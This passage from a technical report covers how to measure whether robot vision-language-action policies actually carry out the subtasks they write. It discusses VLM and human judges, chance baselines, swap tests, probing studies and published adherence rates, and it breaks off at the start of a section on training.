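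The result also depends on how long the motion is observed. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether a robot followed its stated intention to grasp or release something. They compared the width between the gripper's fingers before the text with its most extreme value during the next ten actions. A change of more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction counted as following the text, and one in the opposite direction counted as contradicting it. Smaller changes counted as unchanged, and most cases fell into this group. In those cases the policy may have ignored the text, but the arm may also have been on its way to the object, or the gripper may already have been closed. For a subtask that takes several seconds, the judge needs to see the whole period during which the text applied.

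With the definitions fixed, adherence over $N$ subtasks is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{motion } i \text{ carries out subtask } i]$$

where the term in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. "Carries out" can mean attempts or achieves, and a report should give both rates.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot writes 200 subtasks. Someone compares each one with the step that the task required at that moment, and with what the robot then achieved:

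| Subtask | Robot did what the text named | Robot did the right step instead | Robot did neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | – | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The three figures to report are:

- **Plan quality:** 180 of 200 subtasks were right, or 90 percent.
- **Adherence:** the robot carried out 150 + 8 = 158 subtasks, or 79 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 84 percent.
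- **Success:** the robot did the right step 150 + 10 = 160 times, or 80 percent.

Adherence and success are almost equal, but in 10 cases the robot succeeded by doing something other than the subtask it predicted. Stopping the robot because of its text would have interrupted a correct movement in those cases. The robot carried out 83 percent of the right subtasks but only 40 percent of the wrong ones. Because there were only 20 wrong subtasks, the interval around the 40 percent figure runs from about 22 to 61 percent, and a developer would need many more wrong subtasks to learn whether the text gives warning of mistakes. VLA-OS also scores planning and execution separately, but its executor received only correct plans, so its scores provide no data for the second row of the table.

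The interval of 73 to 84 percent also assumes that the subtasks are independent. If they came from 20 runs of ten subtasks each, with a correlation of 0.2 between subtasks in the same run, they would carry as much information as about 71 independent ones:

$$\frac{200}{1+(10-1)\times0.2}\approx71$$

The interval would then widen to about 68 to 87 percent. Resampling whole runs when calculating it is a simple way to allow for this.

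### Keeping the outcome from the judge

Each clip should stop when its subtask ends, because a judge who has seen the clean kitchen at the end of a run may be generous about an ambiguous movement in the middle. The predicted text can also influence the judge, so it is better to provide a list of the subtasks that were possible in the scene and ask which one, if any, the robot attempted. A separate judge can rate the quality of the plan from the predicted text, the instruction and the images recorded just before the movement.

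Several recent projects hide information from their raters. *PROVE* (2026), which introduces an automatic evaluator for mobile robots, hid the verdicts of the simulator and the evaluator. *R2S-Eval* (2026) hid which policy had produced each video and randomised the order of the two videos in each pair. Raters in both projects saw how the task ended, because neither project was measuring adherence.

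#### Simulator predicates

A simulator records the position of every object, so a short program called a predicate can check whether the plate is in the sink. Predicates take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they test only the conditions someone wrote down. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a bottle-shaking task in which the predicate returned success once the robot had lifted the bottle 3 centimetres, even without any shaking.

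*PROVE* reports thousands of such errors. Raters reviewed 8,677 runs in which the simulator's predicates and the new evaluator gave different verdicts, and they judged the predicates wrong in 95.4 percent of them. This isn't the predicates' overall error rate, because the sample left out every run in which the two agreed.

Most built-in predicates check whole tasks, so testing whether the motion follows a predicted subtask requires new ones. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote subtask predicates for four simulated kitchen tasks. Washing lettuce, for example, had three stages: the water is on, washing has begun, and the simulator's washing counter has reached 25. All 20 successful demonstrations they replayed passed the stages in the expected order. This shows that the predicates accept good runs, but a developer should also replay failures and runs with the wrong object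 to check that the predicates reject them.

Two features of these predicates would need to change for a test of adherence. First, a completed stage stays completed even if the robot later undoes it, which may be one reason some runs in one task passed every stage but still failed the official test. Second, the program checks only the next stage in a fixed order, whereas an adherence test has to check every subtask that was possible. Otherwise, picking up the cup instead of the plate would give the same result as doing nothing.

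#### Human raters

People can judge movements that no predicate covers, and they can judge real robots just as well as simulated ones. In *PROVE*, two raters judged whether a robot had completed its task and agreed on 95.4 percent of 1,000 runs. Finer judgements are harder. When three raters in *R2S-Eval* chose the better of two videos, they were unanimous on about 80 percent of pairs.

The closest evidence on matching words to motion comes from driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had four people label 100 examples in which a model wrote its reasoning and then planned a path. The raters judged, among other things, whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

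$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Agreement between pairs of raters judging driving manoeuvres averaged 0.60, which is only moderate. Robot subtasks may be easier to judge, but a developer should check by having two people label some of the same clips.

Some events are also hard to see on video. *SafeStage* (2026) compares automatic safety checks with human labels and warns that people may miss brief contacts and small changes in position. On a real robot, the gripper's readings can help, since fingers that close completely are probably not holding a plate.

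#### VLM judges

A VLM can label thousands of clips and sometimes agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. In the driving study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of raters on 83 of 94 examples when judging whether the path fitted the manoeuvre. Its average kappa with individual raters was 0.63.

Results on robot arms are less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of successes and failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, though newer models may do better. Judges did well when the outcome was visible in how an object moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with small parts.

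Navasardyan and colleagues looked through some of the errors and found that the VLM judges mostly noticed when a robot had acted on the wrong object, but often missed a slipped grasp or a gripper that had closed on nothing. One judge seemed to score the approach instead of the result, and counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The inspection was informal, but it suggests that VLMs are better at judging whether a robot attempted a subtask than whether it succeeded.

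Fine-tuning judges to detect robot failures has not solved the problem. All five fine-tuned judges did worse than their base models, some slightly and others clearly. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2 percent balanced accuracy for a fine-tuned judge on new episodes from a familiar type of robot. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots, however, the judge ranked successes above failures no better than its base model did. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. In *FailBench*, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

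Judges can also be biased toward success or toward failure. In *FailBench*, one strong model's reasoning tended to treat unclear cases as successes. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026) erred toward failure, matching human labels on 78 of 100 real clips but recognising 90 percent of failures and only 66 percent of successes.

If a judge recognises a share $s$ of the subtasks that the robot carried out and a share $f$ of those it did not, the rate it reports is

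$$A_{\text{reported}} = sA+(1-f)(1-A)$$

With the error rates from *OSCAR*, a true adherence of 79 percent would appear as 54 percent. A developer who has measured $s$ and $f$ can solve for the true rate:

$$A=\frac{A_{\text{reported}}+f-1}{s+f-1}=\frac{0.542+0.90-1}{0.66+0.90-1}\approx0.79$$

A hypothetical judge with $s=0.90$ and $f=0.64$ would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.77. It would report 79 percent adherence correctly, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel, but it would report the 40 percent adherence on wrong subtasks as 58 percent, hiding much of the difference that matters most. The developer therefore needs to measure $s$ and $f$ on hand-labelled clips from the same robot, including enough clips with wrong subtasks to check the error rates on those too.

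### How much agreement chance would produce

A robot that ignores its text will still sometimes do what the text names. In π0.5's instruction-following test, which used five objects, this chance baseline was about 20 percent. The target was the farthest object because, if it had been in front, a policy that always took the nearest object would have seemed to follow every command.

The baseline also indicates how many trials the test needs. A policy that guesses among five objects has about a 3 percent chance of getting at least five right in ten trials, so five correct choices are fairly good evidence that the words affect what the policy chooses.

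Predicted subtasks need a different baseline, because the policy chooses them itself and favours some over others. If $p_k$ is the share of texts that name subtask $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of movements that carry it out, the agreement expected from unrelated text and motion is

$$A_{\text{chance}}=\sum_k p_kq_k$$

This gives a chance agreement of 58 percent in the earlier example, where the robot chose a plate 70 percent of the time and a cup 30 percent. An adherence of 79 percent would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, since $(0.79-0.58)/(1-0.58)=0.5$. With a baseline of 20 percent, the same adherence would be 74 percent of the way.

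To estimate the baseline from a log, the developer can group moments in which the same subtasks were possible, shuffle the subtask texts within each group, and recalculate adherence. Shuffling across the whole task would make the baseline too low, because it would pair "close the drawer" with moments when the drawer was already shut. Moments with only one sensible subtask have a baseline near 100 percent, so they are almost useless for testing whether the policy uses its text.

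The scoring rule can also raise the baseline. In a driving test, Karnik and colleagues counted a statement such as "slow down" as followed if the car's speed fell. They compared the car's average speed over the half second before the statement with the lowest of three half-second averages from the next second. If the car held a steady speed and the four measurements varied independently, one of the later three would be the lowest 75 percent of the time, and the statement would count as followed. The windows overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but it could still be well above zero. Applying the same rule at moments when the model wrote nothing about braking would give the baseline.

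### Words that cause an action and words that agree with it

Adherence well above chance doesn't prove that the text controls the motion. The network could choose the plate from the image, write "pick up the plate", and pass the same choice to the action expert through the image features. Text and movement would then agree every time, but if someone changed the text to "pick up the cup", the arm would still go to the plate.

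Foutter and colleagues draw this distinction formally. They call a policy mechanistically faithful if its written reasoning is what produces the action. For a policy that writes a single subtask $\hat\ell$, their condition becomes

$$p\big(a\mid \operatorname{do}(\hat\ell=\ell'),\,o\big)=p(a\mid \ell')$$

The operator $\operatorname{do}$ means someone sets the text to $\ell'$, whatever the policy would have written. The right-hand side does not contain the observation $o$, so the image can affect the action only through the words. In the paper's example, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, even if the road ahead would normally lead the policy to go straight.

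No robot arm could satisfy this condition literally, because "pick up the cup" doesn't specify where the cup is, so the action step has to use the image to locate it. A more suitable requirement is that changing the text while keeping the image fixed redirects the movement to whatever the new text names.

Testing behavioural consistency, the weaker property, requires only recorded runs. Foutter and colleagues check whether successive parts of a record fit together, such as the scene and its description, or the stated manoeuvre and the path. A run passes only if every pair fits. For a subtask policy, the two main checks are whether the subtask fits the scene, which tests plan quality, and whether the motion fits the subtask, which tests adherence.

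They prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes, provided the judge makes no mistakes. If the action comes only from the words "turn right", and the policy turns those words into a right turn, the path must match the words. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness, so a clear mismatch is evidence that the policy isn't faithful. But this holds only if the policy turns the words into the action they describe. A robot that always picked up the cup when its text was "pick up the plate", and the plate when its text was "pick up the cup", would be controlled by its words without ever agreeing with them. A robot can also try to follow its text and drop the plate, so the argument applies better to what a robot attempts than to what it achieves.

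Agreement between the predicted subtask and the motion does not show that the policy acts on its text, because the policy that chose the plate from the image also passes every check. Recorded text and movements may not distinguish the two kinds of policy, so the developer has to change the text and see whether the motion changes with it.

### The swap test

A swap test replaces the predicted subtask with another one that the robot could carry out in the same scene:

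1. Find a moment when at least two subtasks are possible, such as an empty gripper above a counter with a plate and a cup. The arm should not have started towards either object.
2. Let the policy write its subtask, and save the state of the scene and the random noise for the next action chunk.
3. Run the policy from that state with its own text, inserted by the same method as the replacement will be.
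4. Restore the state and the noise, replace the text, and run the policy again. Keep the new text in place until the subtask would normally end, so that the policy doesn't overwrite it.
5. Have a judge who has not seen either text decide which object the robot went for in each run.

For a policy that wrote "pick up the plate", the effect of the text is

$$\Delta=P(\text{cup}\mid \operatorname{do}(\text{"pick up the cup"}))-P(\text{cup}\mid \operatorname{do}(\text{"pick up the plate"}))$$

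If the robot goes for the cup in 60 of 100 runs with the new text and in 15 of 100 with the original, the swap has redirected it in a net 45 percent of runs. A policy that ignored the text would score about zero on this measure, even if its motion matched the predicted subtask every time in normal use.

The new subtask has to be feasible, or the robot cannot show that it understood. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) replaced object names using a list from all four LIBERO suites, and most of those objects were missing from the scene being tested. One swap turned "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". If success falls after such a swap, the text evidently matters, but the robot may be confused rather than following the new words.

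The robot also has to be able to do both subtasks. *RoboCasa-Shift* ran its main experiment only on tasks that the policy had completed in at least 12 of 20 normal runs, which left 4 of 16 tasks. A similar screen for a swap test would prevent a weak grasp from being mistaken for a failure to follow the predicted subtask, though the results would then cover only subtasks that the robot does well.

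Inserting text can itself alter the actions, so step 3 reinserts the policy's own words as a control. Trinh and colleagues checked this at one moment and found that the first action changed by up to about a quarter of its largest movement component. Karnik and colleagues also tried replacing the text with gibberish and removing it. Gibberish altered the gripper commands about as often as a reversed claim did, so a changed action is weak evidence unless the change matches what the new text describes. Rewording the original subtask is another useful control, because it should not change which object the robot chooses.

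Averages can hide changes in individual runs. When Wang and colleagues slightly turned a camera in *RoboCasa-Shift*, the overall success rate did not change, but 8 of 80 matched runs did: four went from success to failure and four from failure to success. Researchers who run a swap test should therefore report what happened in each pair of runs.

If the action step receives both the instruction and the subtask, the developer can swap them separately. Trinh and colleagues did this with a policy that writes a short chain of reasoning before it acts:

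| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Written from the correct instruction |
| B | Correct | Object names swapped |
| C | Object names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction |
| D | Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction |

Conditions C and D have the same wrong instruction and the same starting scenes, so a difference between them comes from the reasoning text. Comparing A with B shows how much wrong reasoning harms performance when the instruction is right. Each condition had 600 runs, but the analysis treated the ten tasks as the independent units because runs of the same task resemble each other.

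Developers who can't restore a scene exactly can run a simpler version of the test on recorded data. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) takes the policy's inputs from a successful run and, at each point, generates new actions from the same noise but with a different object in the instruction. The robot never executes these actions, so the method is safe for subtasks that involve knives or glass. But a small change in one chunk of actions doesn't show that the arm would have reached the other object. Many of the recorded states also come from a robot already heading for the original object, and in those states even a policy that uses its text may have learned to finish the grasp despite the new instruction.

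## How often the motion departs from the subtask, and why

A policy can write a correct plan and still fail at its task. *Do What You Say* reports this for a version of π0 fine-tuned with OneTwoVLA's recipe, so that one network alternates between writing text and acting. On ten long LIBERO tasks from the training data, the plans were 100 percent correct, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. In one example, the text named a can of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

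The paper counts completed tasks and doesn't report how often the robot carried out each step. But if the plan is correct and the task fails, the robot must have left at least one step undone. The failure rate on tasks with correct plans is therefore the minimum share of those runs in which the motion departed from a subtask. The true share may be higher, because a robot can also drop an object, pick it up again and finish the task.

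### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

The same paper tests a remedy called SEAL, which works at run time and needs no further training:

1. The network writes its plan, then samples ten different action sequences from the current state. Each one continues until the network would next write text.
2. Parallel copies of the simulator carry out the sequences and supply the images that the network needs along the way.
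3. GPT-4o receives the plan, the first image of the episode and the last image of each simulated sequence. It returns 1 if the sequence fulfilled the plan and 0 if it didn't.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

The researchers ran 50 trials per task. The gains in the table appear to be percentage points:

| Test | Success with selection | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 94–97% | 8% |
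| Reworded instructions or object descriptions | Above 91% | – |
| New background and camera position | 45% | More than 17% over the next-best method |
| New combinations of familiar skills | – | Up to 15% |

Selection does not change the weights, so when it succeeds, the policy could already produce a movement that fitted its plan. Without selection, it might have executed a different one. Some departures were therefore avoidable. However, GPT-4o judges only the result, so it rejects both slipped grasps and reaches for the wrong object. The gains don't show how many of the avoided failures were of each kind.

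Checking against the text seems to matter more than sampling alone. Another method, V-GPS, also drew ten samples but chose among them using a learned estimate of future success. On new combinations of skills it stayed at about 15 percent, no better than plain π0. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking against the text, because V-GPS used a version of π0 that writes no text.

Raising the number of samples from one to ten increased success by 15 percent on the harder combinations, with diminishing returns. A simple model shows why selection has a limit. Suppose that each sampled sequence carries out the plan with probability $p$, and that the judge recognises a share $s$ of the good sequences and a share $f$ of the bad ones. Among the sequences that pass, the share that are really good is

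$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $s=f=0.9$, this is 90 percent if the policy follows its plan half the time, but 50 percent if it follows its plan one time in ten. If the policy never produces the right movement, selection can't help.

With ten samples, the method took 347 milliseconds, mostly to query GPT-4o, compared with about 520 milliseconds for an earlier sampling method. These figures depend on simulating exact copies of the scene. A real kitchen would need a learned model of how objects move or a detailed digital replica, and the researchers tested neither. GPT-4o also misjudged fine contact between the gripper and the object, a weakness that other tests of VLM judges also found.

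### Published rates for policies that write their own text

Karnik and colleagues measured adherence more directly in DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short piece of reasoning before every ten actions. Across 1,509 simulated episodes, 81 percent of these texts included an intention to grasp or release something. After those texts, the gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0 percent of the time, in the opposite direction 14.9 percent, and by no more than 2 millimetres the remaining 76.1 percent.

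The cases in which the gripper moved are more informative than those in which it stayed still, because a still gripper doesn't necessarily mean the policy ignored the text. After the text named a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. Some of those closures may have been correct, because the text can be wrong. In a separate sample, a VLM judged about 31 percent of the policy's stated action choices to be wrong. If the text mistakenly names a release when the robot should be gripping a plate, closing the gripper is the right movement.

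Replacing the text gives stronger evidence that this policy makes little use of what it writes:

| Text supplied to DeepThinkVLA | Success in 100 episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86 |
| Corrected | 89 |
| "Grasp" and "release" exchanged | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 points. In a larger test, Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer the policy's text towards correct statements as the policy wrote it. The share of correct action choices rose from 69 to 86 percent, but task success stayed at about 78 percent. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The text evidently affected the robot's movements, but the movements did not reliably follow what the text said.

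Other policies depend on their text much more. When Karnik and colleagues steered the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy, collisions fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent on 300 difficult scenes. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), removing the written reasoning from a small robot policy lowered its success from 100 percent to zero. This shows that the policy needs some text, but it may have failed only because it never encountered such an input in training.

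The closest published figures measure quite different things:

| System | Source of the text | What counts as carrying it out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | The policy | Gripper moves more than 2 mm in the stated direction within ten actions | 9.0% |
| CoRAct | Not specified for this measurement | Gripper state in the actions matches the text | 69.8%, or 91.8% after training that rewards agreement |
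| VLA-OS, separate executor | Correct plans from the researchers | Executor completes the subtask from a clean start | 84% |
| LADDER, low-level policies | Instructions from the benchmark | Robot completes a task with only one step | 85.4% |

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report the CoRAct figure in *From Reasoning to Action*. Their policy writes the intended movement, rotation and gripper state as numbers, which is far more detailed than "pick up the plate". A gripper is usually either open or closed, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The VLA-OS figure is the execution score described earlier. The last row comes from *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with one to ten steps.

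These figures don't give a general adherence rate. None of them measures adherence over whole subtasks that the policy chose and wrote itself, as π0.5 does. The π0.5 tests described earlier measured task progress and responses to a person's instruction. A developer therefore has to measure adherence on their own policy, and should not assume that it is close to either 9 or 85 percent.

### Indirect evidence from swapped instructions

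Many more experiments have tested policies that receive an instruction from a person and write no subtask. This evidence is indirect, but it is relevant because an action step has to use a predicted subtask in much the same way as these policies use an instruction. The main difference is that a predicted subtask usually fits the scene, because the same network chose it from the same images, while experimenters who swap the instruction deliberately pick one that conflicts with what the network would have chosen. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when a person corrects the text than of how often text and movement disagree in ordinary use.

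In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of π0.5 fine-tuned to put a named fruit on a plate. They kept the simulated scene the same and changed the name, for example from "pear" to "peach". The robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 70 percent, but the policy was clearly not choosing the fruit by name.

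They then kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The robot grasped the named fruit in 3 of 18 trials and otherwise went to where that fruit had been. So the policy had mostly learned to reach for a location, not simply for pears. The count of 3 may slightly understate how well it followed the instruction, because the measure doesn't distinguish a failed grasp of the right fruit from a reach for the wrong one.

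*Encoded but Not in Control* reports the same pattern in four policies. π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, while Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future video. The researchers changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach, and recorded which object the robot approached or tried to handle:

| Policy | Setting | Newly named object (%) | Original object (%) |
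|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Fast-WAM | LIBERO-Object | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Six real scenes | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Six real scenes | 4.2 | 94.2 |

With the normal instructions, all four policies succeeded at least 98 percent of the time on LIBERO-Object. How often a policy still completes the original task after the instruction is replaced probably depends on the checkpoint and on the new instruction. Here π0.5 did so in 69.5 percent of trials, but in the instruction swap by Li and colleagues described earlier, it kept only about a third of its normal success on the same suite.

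### Targets that the network encodes but does not act on

*Encoded but Not in Control* tested whether the robots reach for the wrong object because the new name gets lost inside the network. It trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal features. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even though the robots nearly always reached for the original one.

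The probes read the features at the positions of the instruction's own tokens, and a token for "peach" starts out with information about the word "peach". High accuracy therefore shows only that the network had not erased the name, not that the name reached the part of the network that produces movements.

The researchers also converted the network's intermediate features into provisional action predictions at each layer. Naming another visible object changed these predictions more than naming an absent one, and replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence changed them most. The wording therefore affects how the network computes actions, even though the arm rarely goes to the newly named object.

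They also estimated how much each type of input contributes to the actions through attention. In π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26 to 28 percent of the total on LIBERO, 9.7 percent on real robots and 1.7 percent on RoboTwin. An instruction with a small share may still have strong control over the actions, since a single word can be enough to choose between a plate and a cup. In one π0.5 example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the new name still fell on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped the tomato sauce.

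Fine-tuning may weaken the link between subtask and motion. π0.5's features for different instructions grouped mainly by the object named before fine-tuning, but features in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene afterwards. When the researchers split the features into 12 components, every component shifted from object towards scene in all the layers they analysed from the second onwards. They don't claim that this shift causes the wrong movements, and these measurements couldn't establish that.

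Bhardwaj and colleagues did intervene on the features, but they studied task progress instead of object names. They could read from π0.5's features how much of a task remained. When they altered the features to indicate more progress, the policy's actions did not become those of a later stage. They tried only one direction, at one layer and with one strength, so another intervention might have worked. Still, a network may not use the information a developer finds in it in the way the developer expects.

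*RoboFollow* (2026) describes a similar gap between understanding and action, but its policies also had trouble with understanding. In one test, they answered only one, two and three of 20 questions about the objects in a scene. Better encoding might help such policies, but it would do little for a policy that already encodes the name and still reaches elsewhere.

### Separating the causes

At least five things can make a movement differ from its subtask, and they need different remedies. A log of text and movement, with a few repeated trials, can help to distinguish them:

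| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| The scene predicts the action | The robot makes the usual movement for that scene, whatever the text names |
| The subtask is vague | More specific wording redirects the robot from the same starting state |
| The object is unfamiliar | The robot fails with this object under any wording, but does the same step with familiar ones |
| The subtask is outdated | The movement fits the scene and matches an earlier or later subtask |
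| Motor control fails | The gripper goes to the named object but does not complete the step |

#### Scenes that predict the action

This cause has the strongest support. The swaps described above come mainly from LIBERO-Object, where each training scene has its own target. In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, all ten tasks share one kitchen layout. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints the instruction for a different task in that kitchen. The robots completed the new task in 92.0 and 96.0 percent of episodes, almost exactly as often as they succeeded with the original instructions.

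The same type of model followed a swapped instruction about 1 percent of the time in one suite and over 90 percent of the time in the other. The checkpoints and tasks differ, but a general inability to use language cannot explain the contrast. The difference probably comes from how much information the instructions added to the images during training, as expected from the information limit described at the start.

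Jang and colleagues then removed the instruction. All six checkpoints, including π0.5, started moving in all 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of episodes, and π0.5 had the highest rate. Each checkpoint tended toward one or two tasks, and π0.5 tended to put the bowl on the plate.

When given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the two GR00T checkpoints still completed some other task in 61 and 73 percent of episodes. The danger for a policy that writes subtasks is that its planner may name an object that isn't there. An action step trained like these checkpoints would probably do something anyway, and a person reading the subtask could not tell what.

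Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six checkpoints from moving. A separate check worked better. It compared the first action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk for an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. For five checkpoints, this stopped at least 96 percent of episodes with missing or meaningless instructions and wrongly stopped no more than 5 percent of normal ones. For π0.5, it wrongly stopped the arm on 22 percent of normal instructions and let through 34 percent of episodes in which the instruction was "xxx". The check is least reliable for a policy with strong default movements, because these look the same whether or not someone asked for them.

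#### Vague subtasks and unfamiliar objects

There is much less evidence that vague wording is a cause. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* gives the example "grasp the screw", which could illustrate either cause, since the paper attributes the problem to unspecific wording but also reports that the policy did not recognise the screw. Gao and colleagues found that their VLA-OS executor carried out visual plans more reliably than language plans. This suggests that words leave out some useful detail, but the two kinds of plan also differ in other ways.

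A planner can easily mistake an ordinary control error for a problem with the subtask's wording. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a planner that watches the robot's attempts and revises its subtasks. When the robot failed to put a blue block on a green one and left it close by, the planner could respond with "directly on top of the center of the green block", even though the original instruction was clear. The planner also tended to keep using a subtask that had worked once, even after it failed several times.

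Chance can make a rewording look effective. If the robot stacks the blocks 40 percent of the time under either wording, it will fail with the old wording and then succeed with the new one in $0.6\times0.4=24$ percent of cases. A developer needs to test both wordings repeatedly from the same state before concluding that the old one was vague.

For unfamiliar objects, the best evidence is still the π0.5 experiment, in which removing web data made the robot worse at following instructions about new categories of object. *Do What You Say* adds that a policy can tie a word to the wrong object. When the researchers described objects by different properties, these associations led to some wrong movements even though the plans were correct. New wording reduced success much less than a new background and camera position, which left success at 45 percent even with selection. Those changes may give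 a familiar object an unfamiliar appearance or position in the image.

#### Outdated subtasks

The clearest evidence on outdated text is that PDRVLA succeeded less often when it kept each subtask for 32 action chunks. That experiment measured task success, not how often the robot departed from the old text. Following outdated text can hurt performance as much as departing from it can help.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studied a planner and a separate actor in simple grid-world puzzles. A language model classified their failures and found that the planner and actor disagreed about the state of the puzzle in 85.0 percent of them. The actor did not pursue its assigned subgoal in 31.1 percent, and some failures had both problems. Another 8.4 percent had neither problem and came from limited ability. Therefore, the actor departed from its subgoal without such a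 disagreement in no more than 6.6 percent of failures ($100-85.0-8.4$). The percentages won't carry over to robots, because grid worlds have no slipping grasps or late camera images. But they suggest checking whether the predicted subtask fits the current scene before attributing a failure to the action step.

A subtask can also change too early. In *LADDER*, planners that didn't check results left 32.6 to 43.4 percent of all subgoals unfinished because they moved on too soon. With a VLM checking each result, the share fell to 3.4 percent. In a separate test, the VLM recognised 97 percent of unfinished subgoals but only 59 percent of finished ones, so the robot may often be told to repeat a step it has already completed. A log would then show a mismatch even though the robot had carried out the subtask.

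#### Motor failure

Sometimes the robot goes to the right object and simply fails to handle it. Published estimates of how often this happens disagree widely:

- Xu and colleagues classified 20 trials in which π0.5 received two jobs in one prompt. All 20 failed because of language. In 12, the robot did the wrong job or switched at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it chose the wrong target within a job.
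- *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) attributes about 75 percent of its policy's failures on a real robot to the wrong goal and about 25 percent to execution, such as a slipping gripper or a small misalignment.
- *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which compares policies on a small robot arm, reports the opposite emphasis for π0.5. Of the policies tested, it had the fewest failures of understanding, but it still had many unstable grasps and repeated movements.

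The differences probably come as much from the tests as from the policies. Working out what to do is hard when a prompt contains two jobs, but when it contains one clear job, the main thing that can go wrong is the handling.

*LADDER* is helpful here because it includes a condition with correct subgoals. The simulator told the policy what to do next, confirmed when it had finished, and let it retry after a failure. If each step had succeeded at the 85.4 percent rate from single-step tasks, independently of the others, five steps would have succeeded together

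$$0.854^5\approx45\%$$

of the time, even without retries. The measured figure was 11.1 percent, which corresponds to about 64 percent per step. Longer tasks put more objects on the table, and one difficult object could use up the time for all the others.

Most of these tasks therefore went unfinished even when the text was correct. The tasks were feasible, since a system in which GPT-6 Astra called ready-made movement routines completed 62.0 percent of them overall. No system built on a learned policy completed more than 29.6 percent. The GPT-6 Astra system, however, used exact depth information from the simulator, which the learned policies did not have.

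Even so, *LADDER* cannot attribute all of the shortfall to motor control. Its low-level policies often spent most of their time moving aimlessly or trying to reach the target. A robot that cannot reach the cup can look the same on video as one that has misinterpreted the word "cup". A developer can tell them apart by placing the cup alone on the table in the same position. If the robot then picks it up reliably, its motor control is good enough, and the other objects were drawing it away or blocking it.

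## Training the motion to match the predicted subtask

Choosing among sampled movements at run time can bring the motion closer to the predicted subtask, but it doesn't change the network's weights. The usual training losses don't measure how well the two match, because each loss compares one output with its own label. For a frame labelled "pick up the plate", the text loss doesn't depend on how the arm would move, nor does the action loss depend on which subtask the network would write.

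A developer who wants to reward agreement directly has to sample a subtask and the movement that follows it, then score the pair:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\ell\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,\ell)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,\hat\ell)}\big[R(\hat\ell,a)\big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the motion carries out the subtask and 0 otherwise. The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\hat\ell,a)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\hat\ell)\big)\Big]$$

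The $\hat\ell$ term changes the text the network generates, and the $a$ term changes the robot's motion. Training can therefore raise agreement between the two by making the robot follow its text more closely, or by making the text a better forecast of what the robot was going to do anyway. Either change helps someone who only reads the text, but correcting the text is useful only if the motion responds to it.

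### Scoring subtasks against trajectories

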